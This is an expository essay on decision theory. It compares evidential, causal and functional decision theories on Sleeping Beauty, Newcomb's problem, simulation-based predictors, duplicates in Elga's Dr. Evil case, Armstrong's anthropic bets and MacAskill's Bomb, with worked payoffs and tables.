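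This works only if she is a causal decision theorist. An EDT halfer assumes that if she accepts the bet at this waking, she also accepts it at any other. Accepting then gains her $10 on heads and loses her $20 on tails. With a credence of 1/2 in each, she expects to lose $5 by accepting, so she refuses. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this to defend halfing and argues that CDT is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem.

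In 2010 the philosopher R. A. Briggs proved that EDT halfers and CDT thirders are both safe from Dutch books in problems of this kind. As Conitzer explains the proof, both accept a bet exactly when

> Σ Cr(W) · N(W) · X(W) > 0

Here Cr(W) is a halfer's credence in world W, N(W) is the number of wakings in W, and X(W) is what the bet pays at each waking in W. The EDT halfer multiplies by N(W) because she assumes she makes the same choice at every waking. The CDT thirder considers only her present choice, but her credence in W already includes the factor N(W).

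An EDT thirder multiplies by N(W) twice. This costs her money when the visible box holds $600,000 and she faces the 75% predictor, who simulates the agent on tails and fills box B at random on heads. Cooper and colleagues don't discuss this amount, but the figures below follow from their model. On heads, one-boxing is worth $500,000 on average and two-boxing $1,100,000. On tails, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $600,000.

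| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ex ante value | $750,000 | $850,000 |
| EDT with halfing | $750,000 | $850,000 |
| EDT with thirding | $833,333 | $766,667 |

The EDT halfer weights heads and tails equally and takes both boxes, which is the best policy. The EDT thirder takes one box because she counts the simulation twice. Her $400,000 advantage for one-boxing on tails already includes the effects of both choices, since she assumes that the simulation and the real agent choose alike. She then gives tails twice the weight of heads because tails contains two instances. She chooses wrongly whenever the visible box holds between $500,000 and about $666,667. Conitzer notes that Briggs also found a Dutch book against EDT thirders.

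A result similar to Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem for CDT thirders holds for EDT halfers. Tewolde and colleagues restate it from Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 paper. If an agent follows an ex ante optimal policy, she never expects to gain by changing her response to her present observation everywhere she might make it. The result requires a form of halfing called double halving, in which she rules out the courses of events that never contain her present observation and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. A double halfer who learns that it is Monday keeps her credence in heads at 1/2, whereas Lewis's halfer raises hers to 2/3. Kai Draper and Joel Pust devised a Dutch book that exploits this rise, in which Beauty is told that it is Monday before she is offered a bet. It doesn't work on double halfers because their credence doesn't rise.

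If the agent can make only one observation, only the best policies pass this test. CDT with thirding also lets some worse policies pass. Suppose the exits in the driver problem are worth 1 and 0 and the motel is worth 2. A CDT thirder who plans always to exit has no reason to change, but an EDT double halfer compares whole policies, sees that always continuing is worth 2, and changes her plan.

When there are several possible observations, the EDT agent too can settle on a policy that isn't the best, because the test considers changing her response to one observation while her responses to the others stay the same. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, she can settle on a policy worth 1 although another is worth 1.25. To reach the better policy, she would have to change her responses to two observations at once.

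### A Dutch book with coloured rooms

Conitzer thinks that the assumption about other observations is unreasonable for an EDT agent, and without it he can construct a Dutch book against such an agent. Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she doesn't remember Monday's waking. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells her, for $20, a bet that pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her, for $24, a bet that pays $33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

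Suppose she wakes in a white room. The rooms could be white then grey, white then black, or black then white. Halfers and thirders agree that these are equally likely, because each contains exactly one white room. A CDT agent therefore expects the second bet to pay 2/3 × $33 = $22 and refuses it. An EDT agent reasons that if she accepts it in a white room, she would also accept it in a black one. If the coin landed "opposite", she makes $9 on each of two bets, and otherwise she loses $24 once:

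> 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4

She accepts and loses $2 overall, whichever way the coins land. She goes wrong because she counts her winnings from black rooms but not her losses there. She would lose money in a black room only in the black-then-grey case, which she ruled out when she saw white.

She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer replies that this would be absurd if, for example, a brain examination had shown that colour doesn't influence how she decides. He says that if you see Kim being kind to someone on her left, you should expect her to be kind to people on her right too.

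He calls the result a serious blow to EDT, though he doubts that such arguments apply where an act is evidence about a lesion or a predictor instead of about similar choices. The result also depends on updating. Before the experiment, Beauty can work out that accepting the second bet in every white and black room would either gain her $18 or lose her $24, with equal probability, for an average loss of $3. An EDT agent who chooses her policy at that point will refuse the second bet.

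### Where updateless EDT and FDT differ

An updateless EDT agent conditions on her whole policy, so she follows the ex ante optimal policy by definition. She agrees with an FDT agent about both the transparent boxes and XOR blackmail.

An updateless EDT agent differs from an FDT agent when her policy is correlated with something that doesn't depend on her decision function. For example, MacAskill's predictor forecasts an agent's choice from her ancestry alone, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. If the agent doesn't know her ancestry, taking one box is some evidence that she is Scottish and that the opaque box is full. An updateless EDT agent takes one box if this evidence is strong enough to outweigh the $1,000. An FDT agent takes both, because she holds her ancestry fixed when she considers different outputs. An ordinary EDT agent who knew she was Scottish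 would also take both, because her choice would give her no further evidence about the forecast. An updateless EDT agent with the same knowledge doesn't condition on it, so she may still take one.

The smoking lesion also raises this issue. An updateless agent can't use the tickle defence as it stands, because she doesn't revise her probabilities when she notices a craving. But she can choose a policy for that observation, such as "smoke if I have the craving". If people with and without the lesion are equally likely to adopt this policy, adopting it is no evidence of cancer. It gains her $1,000 whenever she has the craving, so she smokes, as an FDT agent does. If people with the lesion are more likely to adopt the policy, adopting it is evidence of cancer, and she may refrain, whereas an FDT agent still smokes.

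The updateless EDT agent's choice of policy therefore depends heavily on whether a correlation found in other people holds for someone who reasons as she does. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about a population of EDT agents applies here too. If everyone used her method and started from the same prior, they would all choose the same policy, and nobody could tell from that choice who had the lesion or who was Scottish. A predictor who works out what her method recommends would still be accurate.

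## Whether you could be the predictor's model, and whose winnings you would then care about

A CDT agent who thinks she may be a simulation takes one box because doing so might cause the real agent to find $1,000,000. Her reasoning fails if the predictor forecasts without simulating her, if she can tell that she isn't the simulation, or if as the simulation she wouldn't care what the real agent wins.

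### Must a good predictor simulate?

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* claims a reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator. If the predictor's model left out some process in your head, you could let that process decide, and the predictor would have to guess. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the example of taking one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You probably don't know whether they do until you add them up, so the choice is random from your point of view, but a detailed enough simulation of your thoughts would do the same sum.

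This argument shows that a predictor needs something like a simulation to predict people who try to evade it. Most people have no reason to try. As Neal points out, the usual arguments lead people to prefer either one box or two, and someone who has a preference gains nothing by basing the choice on her phone number. A predictor could therefore be right about 99% of people and still be unable to predict the few who try to evade it.

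Neal thinks that only near-perfect prediction requires a simulation. EDT and CDT already disagree when the predictor is right slightly more than half the time, and he describes how someone with enough money and few scruples could do that well with present technology. The predictor sorts people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and checks whether people in each category have mostly taken one box or two. Philosophy students probably differ from other people even in how much they like popcorn, so they probably also differ in how they choose between the boxes. This method doesn't simulate anyone, so Neal recommends taking both boxes. If the predictor is almost perfect, he recommends taking one. He considers both recommendations applications of CDT.

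Prediction by category doesn't always produce a Newcomb problem, though. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) in which an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that nearly all her fellow students take both boxes, so she can work out in advance that box B is empty, whatever she chooses. Neal repairs the story by supposing that she has just started her studies and doesn't know what the others would do. If she considers herself typical, she can infer from her own choice what philosophy students tend to do, and so what Cassandra forecast. But if she used to be a military intelligence officer, she may think she is unlike the others, and Cassandra could be right 99% of the time without being able to predict people like her.

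A good record can also mislead an agent who randomises. Suppose half of all participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart, but can't foresee the outcome of anyone's randomising, is right 80% of the time. An agent who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that box B is full, whichever choice she ends up making. For these reasons Neal requires that nothing the agent knows about herself should change how accurate she thinks the predictor is, given her choice.

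Even a near-perfect predictor may not need a simulation. In Aaronson's version in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the predictor uses a detailed brain model and has played hundreds of times with you and with other people, without error. But a predictor who had watched you take one box a hundred times could expect you to do it again. A general theory of choice might also be enough to predict you. Neal remarks that perfectly rational participants would all make the same choice, which would make the predictor's task trivial. He excludes this case by requiring that some people choose each way, yet decision theorists usually want to know what a perfectly rational agent would do. If a predictor knows that an agent follows CDT and that the agent is certain she isn't a simulation, it can work out in a few lines of reasoning that she will take both boxes.

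Cooper and colleagues suggest a way to keep the causal argument for one-boxing when the predictor runs no simulation. Perhaps whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. An agent who is sure that the prediction will match her act should then treat it as an exact copy of herself and give some credence to being it, even if it is only a thought in the predictor's mind. Some defenders of FDT find this attractive because the same test, whether something depends on her decision, would determine both what she can influence and what she might be. The drawback is that she would have to take seriously the possibility that she is a piece of reasoning on someone's scratch paper.

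However, matching behaviour can't be enough by itself to make an agent think she might be the thing that matches her. Suppose that in the smoking lesion problem everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The lesion then matches the agent's act perfectly, and if she gave some credence to being the lesion, she would have a causal reason not to smoke. To avoid this result, she would have to give credence only to being things that compute her decision. She would then need an account of when two systems compute the same function, which defenders of FDT haven't yet supplied.

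### Can you tell that you are not the model?

Suppose the predictor does run a simulation. Critics object that you still know you aren't it, because you are conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. Neal's functionalism rules out that stipulation, but someone who rejects functionalism can accept it.

Defenders of the simulation argument reply that the forecast would be unreliable if you and the simulation differed in a way you could act on. If you took both boxes because you are conscious, a simulation without consciousness would lack that reason and might take one. But such a simulation could still go through every step of your reasoning, including "I am conscious, so I am the real one", even though that step is false in its case. It would then take both boxes, as you do, so an accurate forecast doesn't require the simulation to have experiences.

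Whether you can use your consciousness to rule out being the simulation depends on what counts as evidence. If the experience itself is your evidence, you have it and the simulation doesn't, so your credence in being the simulation is zero and CDT recommends taking both boxes. If your evidence is only the judgement that you are conscious, the simulation makes the same judgement, so you can't use it to tell which you are. People who treat experience as evidence and take both boxes will usually find box B empty, because their simulations reason the same way. A causalist who already accepts that two-boxers usually leave with $1,000 won't see this as an objection.

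Outside a thought experiment, an agent could rely on this argument only if she were very sure that simulations lack experience. Doubt about whether the simulation is conscious affects her credence that she is the simulation in the same way as doubt about whether the predictor runs one at all. A 0.2% chance that the simulation is conscious is therefore enough for both halfers and thirders to take one box.

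### Equal credence among duplicates

Suppose the simulation is conscious and its experiences are just like yours. The main argument that you should think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the original comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from an organisation that never lies. It has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, who is sitting in a replica of the base and reading the same message. The organisation will torture Dup unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to any duplicate, but he can't tell whether he is Dup. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be Dup or the original, and should surrender.

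Elga's principle is that two predicaments deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike. It doesn't apply across worlds, so you don't have to give much credence to being a deluded brain in a vat in another world. It also doesn't apply to a simulation without experiences, because being that simulation doesn't feel like anything.

To defend the principle, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They make the duplicate however the coin lands, and Al and the duplicate wake up in states that feel the same. Al knew the plan beforehand. When he wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%, and it should still be 10% if he supposes that he is Al. Elga argues that it should also be 10% if he supposes that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the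 duplicate. Only one set of credences satisfies all these conditions:

| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

Each tails predicament has to be nine times as likely as "heads and Al", so the two tails predicaments are equally likely. They must add up to 90%, which gives 45% each and leaves 5% for each heads predicament.

The condition that combines "heads and Al" with "tails and the duplicate" needs defending. Elga supports it with a version in which the researchers let Al wake only on heads and the duplicate wake only on tails. Whoever wakes knows that one of these two combinations is true. Elga thinks this person has learned nothing about the toss since the night before, so he should still give heads 10%. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads, and people who reasoned this way would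 be wrong 90% of the time. Some critics reply that Elga's argument is circular, because keeping the credence at 10% is justified only if one already gives equal credence to being Al and being the duplicate.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot a probability of 1/37. Nobody has a comparable reason to give a precise probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks ignorance about which duplicate you are is uncertainty of this kind. You should treat two duplicates alike, but you can do that by giving each the same range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8 or even 0 to 1.

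He also denies that the man who wakes has to keep his 10% credence in heads. Suppose Mack rolls a die to choose which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows this and gives a probability of 1/6 to the die landing on two, but she knows nothing about horses. When she hears Mack celebrating a win, she learns that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. Her probability for the die can become as imprecise as her opinion of the horse. In the same way, the man who wakes learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

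Weatherson adds that equal credence is a problem if there are infinitely many duplicates. If each has a serial number and you think you are equally likely to have any of them, you must give probability zero to having any particular number, although you are certain to have one. He considers this strong but not conclusive evidence against Elga's principle.

This dispute may not affect the choice in Newcomb's problem. For a CDT agent who cares about the real agent's winnings, one-boxing is better by $199,200 if her credence in being the simulation is 0.2 and by $799,800 if it is 0.8, so she takes one box whatever her credence within that range. If her credences range from 0 to 1, one-boxing is anywhere from $1,000 worse to $1,000,000 better, and she needs a further rule to choose.

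Weatherson's remarks about evidence present a bigger problem for the simulation argument. On some philosophers' views, including Timothy Williamson's, two people whose experiences feel the same can have different evidence, because evidence depends on what a person knows. If your evidence includes the fact that you have hands, you can rule out being a brain in a vat, even though the brain would also believe it had hands. Similarly, a real agent could rule out being the simulation and take both boxes. Weatherson accepts that Elga would reject these views and that citing them without argument would beg the question.

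Elga was uncomfortable that, on his principle, the fate of the Earth could depend on which side had made more brains in vats. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of them, each with experiences like his and each facing torture if it surrendered. His enemies could have answered with thousands, and he could have answered with millions.

### Would the simulation care?

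Dr. Evil surrenders for selfish reasons, because if he is Dup, he is the one who will suffer for not surrendering. In Newcomb's problem, the simulation's choice benefits someone else. Let w be the value that the agent, if she were the simulation, would place on a dollar for the real agent, compared with a dollar for herself. If she has a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation, one-boxing is better by

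> 0.5 × w × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000

If she values the real agent's money as her own, w is 1 and one-boxing is better by $499,500. If she is purely selfish, w is 0 and one-boxing is worse by $500, so she takes both boxes even though she thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the simulation. If the predictor also lets the simulation enjoy the contents of the imitation boxes, one-boxing is worse by $1,000, because taking both boxes then gains her $1,000 whichever instance she is.

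Selfishness also removes the causal reason for paying in counterfactual mugging. When a selfish agent hears that the coin landed tails, paying loses her $100 if she is real and gains her nothing if she is the simulation. With a credence of 1/2 in each, she expects to lose $50 by paying.

People who present the simulation argument usually assume that the two instances want the same thing. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson describes the real you and the simulated you as "tethered together" and sharing common interests. The student defends the assumption by suggesting that someone designing an agent to maximise utility would want it to behave this way. That is a reason for a designer to build in shared goals, but it doesn't give an agent who lacks them a reason to take one box. Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem require participants to care only about the money they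 themselves receive. Under those conditions, the argument works only if the simulation counts the real person's winnings as her own.

The predictor can't solve this problem by making the simulation more generous than the real agent, because the simulation might then choose differently. Any concern the simulation has for the real agent has to come from goals that both have. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that agents can state their goals in the same words and want different things. Two nationalists who both put "my country" first may want opposite things if they live in different countries. A simulation and a real agent who each think "I want to be rich" want the money to go to different people, but if each thinks "I want this charity to get $1,000,000", they want the same thing.

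### How goals change the verdicts among copies

Armstrong shows how much depends on such goals by adding a bet to a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a fair coin. On heads, they create one person, who is equally likely to be Sleeping Beauty or Snow White. On tails, they create both women, in separate but identical rooms. Each person they create can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The two women reason identically, so on tails they both buy or both refuse.

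What is the most that Sleeping Beauty should pay? If she wants to maximise the total gains of everyone created, she counts two gains on tails. If she wants to maximise the average gain, she counts only one. If she is selfish, her answer depends on what she means by "me". Armstrong calls her physically selfish if she cares only about the person with her own body, so that Snow White's loss on heads is nothing to her. He calls her psychologically selfish if on heads she cares about whichever woman exists, since that woman is psychologically identical to her. Buying the coupon has these values for her:

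| Outcome | Probability | Total | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Most she should pay | | 67p | 50p | 67p | 50p |

For the physically selfish agent, buying is worth ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x, which is positive when x is below 2/3. An agent who cares only about some cause, and would spend all the winnings on it, has the same limit as one who cares about the total. Armstrong uses only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, so the different prices come entirely from what the agents want, even though one would expect 67p from a thirder and 50p from a halfer.

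These results assume that the copies choose alike. Armstrong extends them to agents who aren't identical by defining a *linking*, a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. Two identical agents with the same belief about their linking will reason from it in the same way and choose alike. The belief that they will choose alike is therefore self-confirming, while the belief that they will choose differently is false. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility given that linking.

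Agents with slightly different tastes can also adopt such a linking. Suppose two agents both want to raise money for the same cause, and each has an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes its colour. They can safely assume they will choose alike if the price is below 67p or above 72p. Between those prices the linking isn't self-confirming, because an agent who believed they would choose alike would buy if she liked the colour and refuse if she didn't.

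A causalist may object that assuming a linking amounts to evidential reasoning. Armstrong answers that every agent, including a causal one, would want other agents and her own future copies to follow the rule. He presents the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains and does not claim it is the ideal theory of rational choice.

If the agent and her simulation in Newcomb's problem adopt the linking that they will choose alike, even a selfish agent takes one box. Suppose the simulation is perfect and she is as likely to be the simulation as the real agent. As the simulation she gets nothing either way, and as the real agent she gets $1,000,000 if both take one box and $1,000 if both take two. One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $999,000 = $499,500 in expectation. Selfish EDT and FDT agents reach the same figure without adopting a linking, because both theories already treat the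 two choices as matching.

### What each theory recommends

The table gives each theory's recommendation in Newcomb's problem when the agent knows the facts in the row and the forecast is accurate. "Function" means the forecast depends on what her decision function outputs, and "correlate" means it depends on something that is only correlated with her choice, such as her ancestry. In the consciousness column, she treats her own experience as evidence that she isn't an unconscious simulation.

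| Simulation run? | Conscious? | Goals | Forecast rests on | CDT | CDT with simulation credence | EDT | FDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | shared | function | two boxes | one box | one box | one box |
| yes | yes | selfish | function | two boxes | two boxes | one box | one box |
| yes | no | either | function | two boxes | two boxes | one box | one box |
| no | – | either | function | two boxes | two boxes | one box | one box |
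| yes, but ignored | either | either | correlate | two boxes | two boxes | one box | two boxes |
| no | – | either | correlate | two boxes | two boxes | one box | two boxes |

Only the CDT agent who gives some credence to being a simulation chooses differently because she doesn't know which instance she is. She takes one box only if she could be a conscious simulation, would care about the real agent's money, and could affect the forecast. If the predictor runs a simulation but ignores the result, she may be that simulation and still have no reason to take one box. If she also gave some credence to being the prediction itself, as Cooper and colleagues suggest, she could take one box in the third and fourth rows too, provided her goals were shared.

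The EDT agent takes one box in every row, as long as her choice is still evidence about the forecast given everything else she knows about herself. The FDT agent takes both boxes when the forecast is based on a correlate of her choice. She does so because of how the predictor made the forecast, not because she is unsure who she is.

A CDT agent doesn't have to be confident that she is in the first row to take one box. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the predictor runs a simulation and a 10% chance that such a simulation would be conscious. If she is a halfer, her credence in being the simulation is 0.5%. If as the simulation she would value each of the real agent's dollars at 50 cents, one-boxing is still better, by

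> 0.005 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.995 × $1,000 = $1,505

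## Whether to follow the best policy when you can see that it costs you

In Bomb, a case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent who follows the best policy knowingly burns to death. She must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to forecast her choice, and put a bomb in Left if and only if it forecast that she would take Right. It errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She reads in a note that it forecast Right, so she knows the bomb is there.

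The FDT agent takes Left. MacAskill doesn't say how bad burning to death is, so suppose it is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the same as dying in the desert in the hitchhiker problem. If her policy is to go left on seeing a bomb, she finds one only when the predictor makes a mistake, and her expected loss is a tiny fraction of a cent. If her policy is to go right, she almost always finds a bomb and loses $100. Going left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

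MacAskill removes the ordinary reasons for taking Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her again, so she has no use for a reputation or a good habit. The bomb is already in the Left box, and choosing that box won't remove it. If she takes Left, she loses a happy life to save $100, whereas someone who takes only one of two full transparent boxes still leaves with $1,000,000.

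MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent who is certain what state the world is in, and how much utility each act would bring her, should choose the act that brings the most. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility for this, because nothing is uncertain. Some people hold that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. He answers that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work as well.

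### The agents who never see the bomb

Demski and others reply that an agent who would go left almost never sees a bomb. Out of a trillion trillion such agents, one on average burns and the rest pay nothing, while agents who would go right pay $100 almost every time. Demski compares the one who burns to a gambler who made a good bet, with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, and lost. Another commenter says that blaming her is like calling airline passengers foolish because their plane crashed.

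Neither comparison quite fits, because the agent in Bomb can still take Right, whereas the gambler can't withdraw her bet once the dice have fallen. A passenger who had boarded sensibly and then found a parachute would use it. Defenders of FDT can answer that if the agent is someone who would take Right, the predictor will almost always have put a bomb in Left. That is true, but a causalist thinks it no longer matters. Schwarz similarly argues that an agent who is already being blackmailed can't choose not to be, so it is irrelevant that people who refuse to pay are rarely blackmailed.

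Demski traces the disagreement to what counts as a decision problem. He thinks the description of a problem should include how agents come to be in it, and that a policy should be scored across every way that process might go. MacAskill asks what an agent should do once it sees the bomb. If the story said only that Left is deadly and Right costs $100, an FDT agent would take Right too.

MacAskill objects that judging by the prior can give absurd advice. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. Judged by your prior, avocado is the better choice. Demski replies that the prior should be used to rank policies, and "take whichever I turn out to like" beats "always take avocado". This answers the sandwich case, where your choice after one discovery doesn't affect what happens after another. The two sides disagree about Bomb, where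 your choice does have such an effect.

Guaranteed Payoffs also applies to the hitchhiker once she has reached the city. She is certain of her situation, and paying the driver would only make her poorer, so the principle implies that she should keep her money. Several commenters take this as a reason to reject the principle. It shows that the principle isn't neutral between the theories, but it gives no new reason to reject the principle to causalists who already think the hitchhiker should keep her money.

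One commenter suspects that Bomb is persuasive because people generally have difficulty thinking about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. Most people would refuse to press a button that pays $100 and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This makes FDT's recommendation less horrifying, but the agent still knowingly pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100.

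The advice also depends on how much the agent trusted the predictor beforehand. Suppose there was a small prior chance that the predictor was a fraud who puts bombs in boxes regardless of what people would do. If that chance was above about 1 in 10,000, a policy of going left has an expected loss of more than $100, so the FDT agent goes right.

### Bomb when you may be the simulation

MacAskill's predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent, so she may be the simulation. He doesn't say what the simulation sees. If the simulation sees that Left is empty and takes it, the predictor will leave the real Left box empty unless it errs. An agent who sees a bomb would therefore know that she is real and that the predictor has erred. FDT and UDT agents take Right in this case, because the best policy is to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb.

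The problem is harder if the simulation sees the bomb and the note. We can analyse it in the same way as the transparent boxes, with these assumptions:

- The predictor runs exactly one simulation, which always sees a bomb. Its rare errors come from mishandling an accurate result.
- The agent can't tell whether she is the simulation, and if she is, she cares about the real agent's losses as her own.
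- The simulation ends when it has chosen, so it never burns.
- A real agent who finds Left empty takes it and pays nothing.

Suppose first that you expect to go left. The simulation always sees a bomb, but the real agent sees one only when the predictor errs, so you are almost certainly the simulation. If you went right this once, the predictor would put a bomb in the real Left box, and the real agent, still following your policy, would take that box and burn. Going left is therefore better by almost exactly $1,000,000. The tiny chance that you are real barely changes this, so going left is ratifiable.

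Now suppose that you expect to go right. The simulation and the real agent both see a bomb, apart from the predictor's rare errors, so you have a credence of 1/2 in being either. If you are the simulation, going left would save the real agent $100. If you are real, it would cost you your life instead of $100, a difference of $999,900. Going left is better by

> 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $999,900 = −$499,900

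Going right is therefore ratifiable too. Thirders and halfers agree about both cases, because their credences differ only by about the predictor's error rate.

The ex ante values confirm this. If you go left with probability q on seeing a bomb, and we ignore the predictor's errors, your expected loss is

> (1 − q) × [q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $100]

The first factor is the chance that the simulation goes right, so that the real agent finds a bomb. The bracket is her average loss when she does. The overall expected loss is $100 if the agent always goes right, nothing if she always goes left, and about $250,000 if she goes left half the time. A small move away from either pure policy increases the loss, so both pass the test. The size of the effect also matches. Near q = 0, the loss rises at a rate of $999,800 per unit of q, and dividing this between the two instances that see the bomb gives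 $499,900 each. Going left just under half the time is also ratifiable, although it is the worst policy.

Causal reasoning therefore supports whichever pure policy you already expect to follow. One commenter argued that you should go left because you are almost certainly a simulation, but that is true only if you expect to go left. If you expect to avoid the bomb by going right, you are as likely to be real as simulated, so causal reasoning favors going right, and you pay $100 that the better policy would have saved.

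The result changes if we drop some of the assumptions. If you care only about the instance you are, you should go right whichever policy you expect to follow, because if you are the simulation, your choice doesn't affect you. A commenter pointed out that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Another replied that since she hasn't done so, she could call going right rational for her, and the first commenter agreed. If the simulation runs until it burns, and you count its death the same as a real one, going left guarantees a death, so going right is the best policy.

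MacAskill says that an EDT agent takes Right, which is true if she knows she is real. If she might be the simulation and cares about the real agent, she takes Left. She treats the simulation's choice and the real agent's choice as matching, so taking Left is evidence that the real agent almost certainly found an empty box, while taking Right is evidence that the real agent paid $100.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026), a forum essay, avoids all these complications by changing the predictor in Bomb. The new predictor is very good at forecasting what you would do on seeing a bomb, but it doesn't simulate you. An agent who is sure that nobody is simulating her has no causal reason to go left. FDT and UDT agents still go left, and a defence of their choice has to rest on the value of the policy.

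### Testing acts or testing theories

The usual argument for that standard is that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem usually end up far richer than two-boxers, whom they taunt with the question, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that EDT agents are badly placed to ask this, because they do as poorly as CDT agents when the boxes are transparent. He wants a "success-first" theory, meaning one whose followers do well in both versions.

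Greene treats a decision problem as an imaginary experiment and asks what the experimenter varies. He uses James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, in which a psychologist offers you a $1,000 bill on Monday while you are on your way to the bank. The previous Friday, the psychologist put $1,000,000 in your account if he predicted you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted you would accept. If the experimenter varies only your act and holds the account fixed, accepting always leaves you $1,000 richer. If she varies the decision theory that people use, and lets the psychologist study them, those whose theory tells them to refuse usually end up with the million.

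Both results follow from the description of the case. Greene concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what to vary, and that presenting their dispute as one about expected utility is a distraction. He favours varying the theory. Weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, but he finds it odd to count rationality as a further handicap. If people are equal in those other respects, the most rational should tend to do best.

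Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Greene denies that the predictor rewards irrationality, since a problem that rewarded irrationality itself would be very different. He thinks causalists should accept that rational agents end up poorer here. Schwarz does accept this, and holds that an agent can be better off being irrational, as when a blackmailer leaves someone alone because she is known to refuse whatever the consequences. A causalist can admit this without supposing that anyone rewards irrationality as such.

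FDT doesn't always do best by Greene's standard. In his causal version, the experiment starts when the agent could first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor in Bomb died before she was born, her choice of theory has no effect on whether Left holds a bomb, so she does better with a theory on which she goes right. Under FDT, she goes left however old the prediction is.

Greene also sees a problem with Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do at the start. On the causal version, the best strategy depends on whether the forecast has already happened, but the agent's initial credences aren't based on any evidence about the date. If they give less than about a 0.1% chance that the forecast is still to come, the theory recommends taking both boxes, even though people whose theory recommends one box do better. Greene considers none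 of the existing success-first theories entirely satisfactory, and he suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate test.

### Which problems are fair tests?

Any decision theory does badly if a demon kills the people who use it. Greene excludes such cases by requiring that the rewards and punishments make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. He compares these cases to a flu treatment trial in which someone poisons all the patients who receive the treatment.

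Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem. Schwarz replies that each theory has its own account of what the outcome depends on. If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causalist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

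Schwarz thinks FDT agents do much worse than CDT agents in an example he calls Procreation. You are deciding whether to have children. Having them would make you miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not exist. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist. FDT therefore advises you to have them, and you are miserable. A CDT agent in your position has no children and a good life.

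Critics of the example object that your father can't have faced exactly this choice unless his own existence depended on his father's choice, and so on without end. Schwarz answers that he said only that you have reason to believe your father faced it. Another commenter calls the comparison unfair because the agents have different options: an FDT agent who refuses to have children would not exist, while a CDT agent who refuses would live well. But this description already relies on FDT's view of what depends on your choice. By Greene's causal test, the theory you adopt can't affect whether your father had you, so by adopting FDT you give up a good life and gain nothing.

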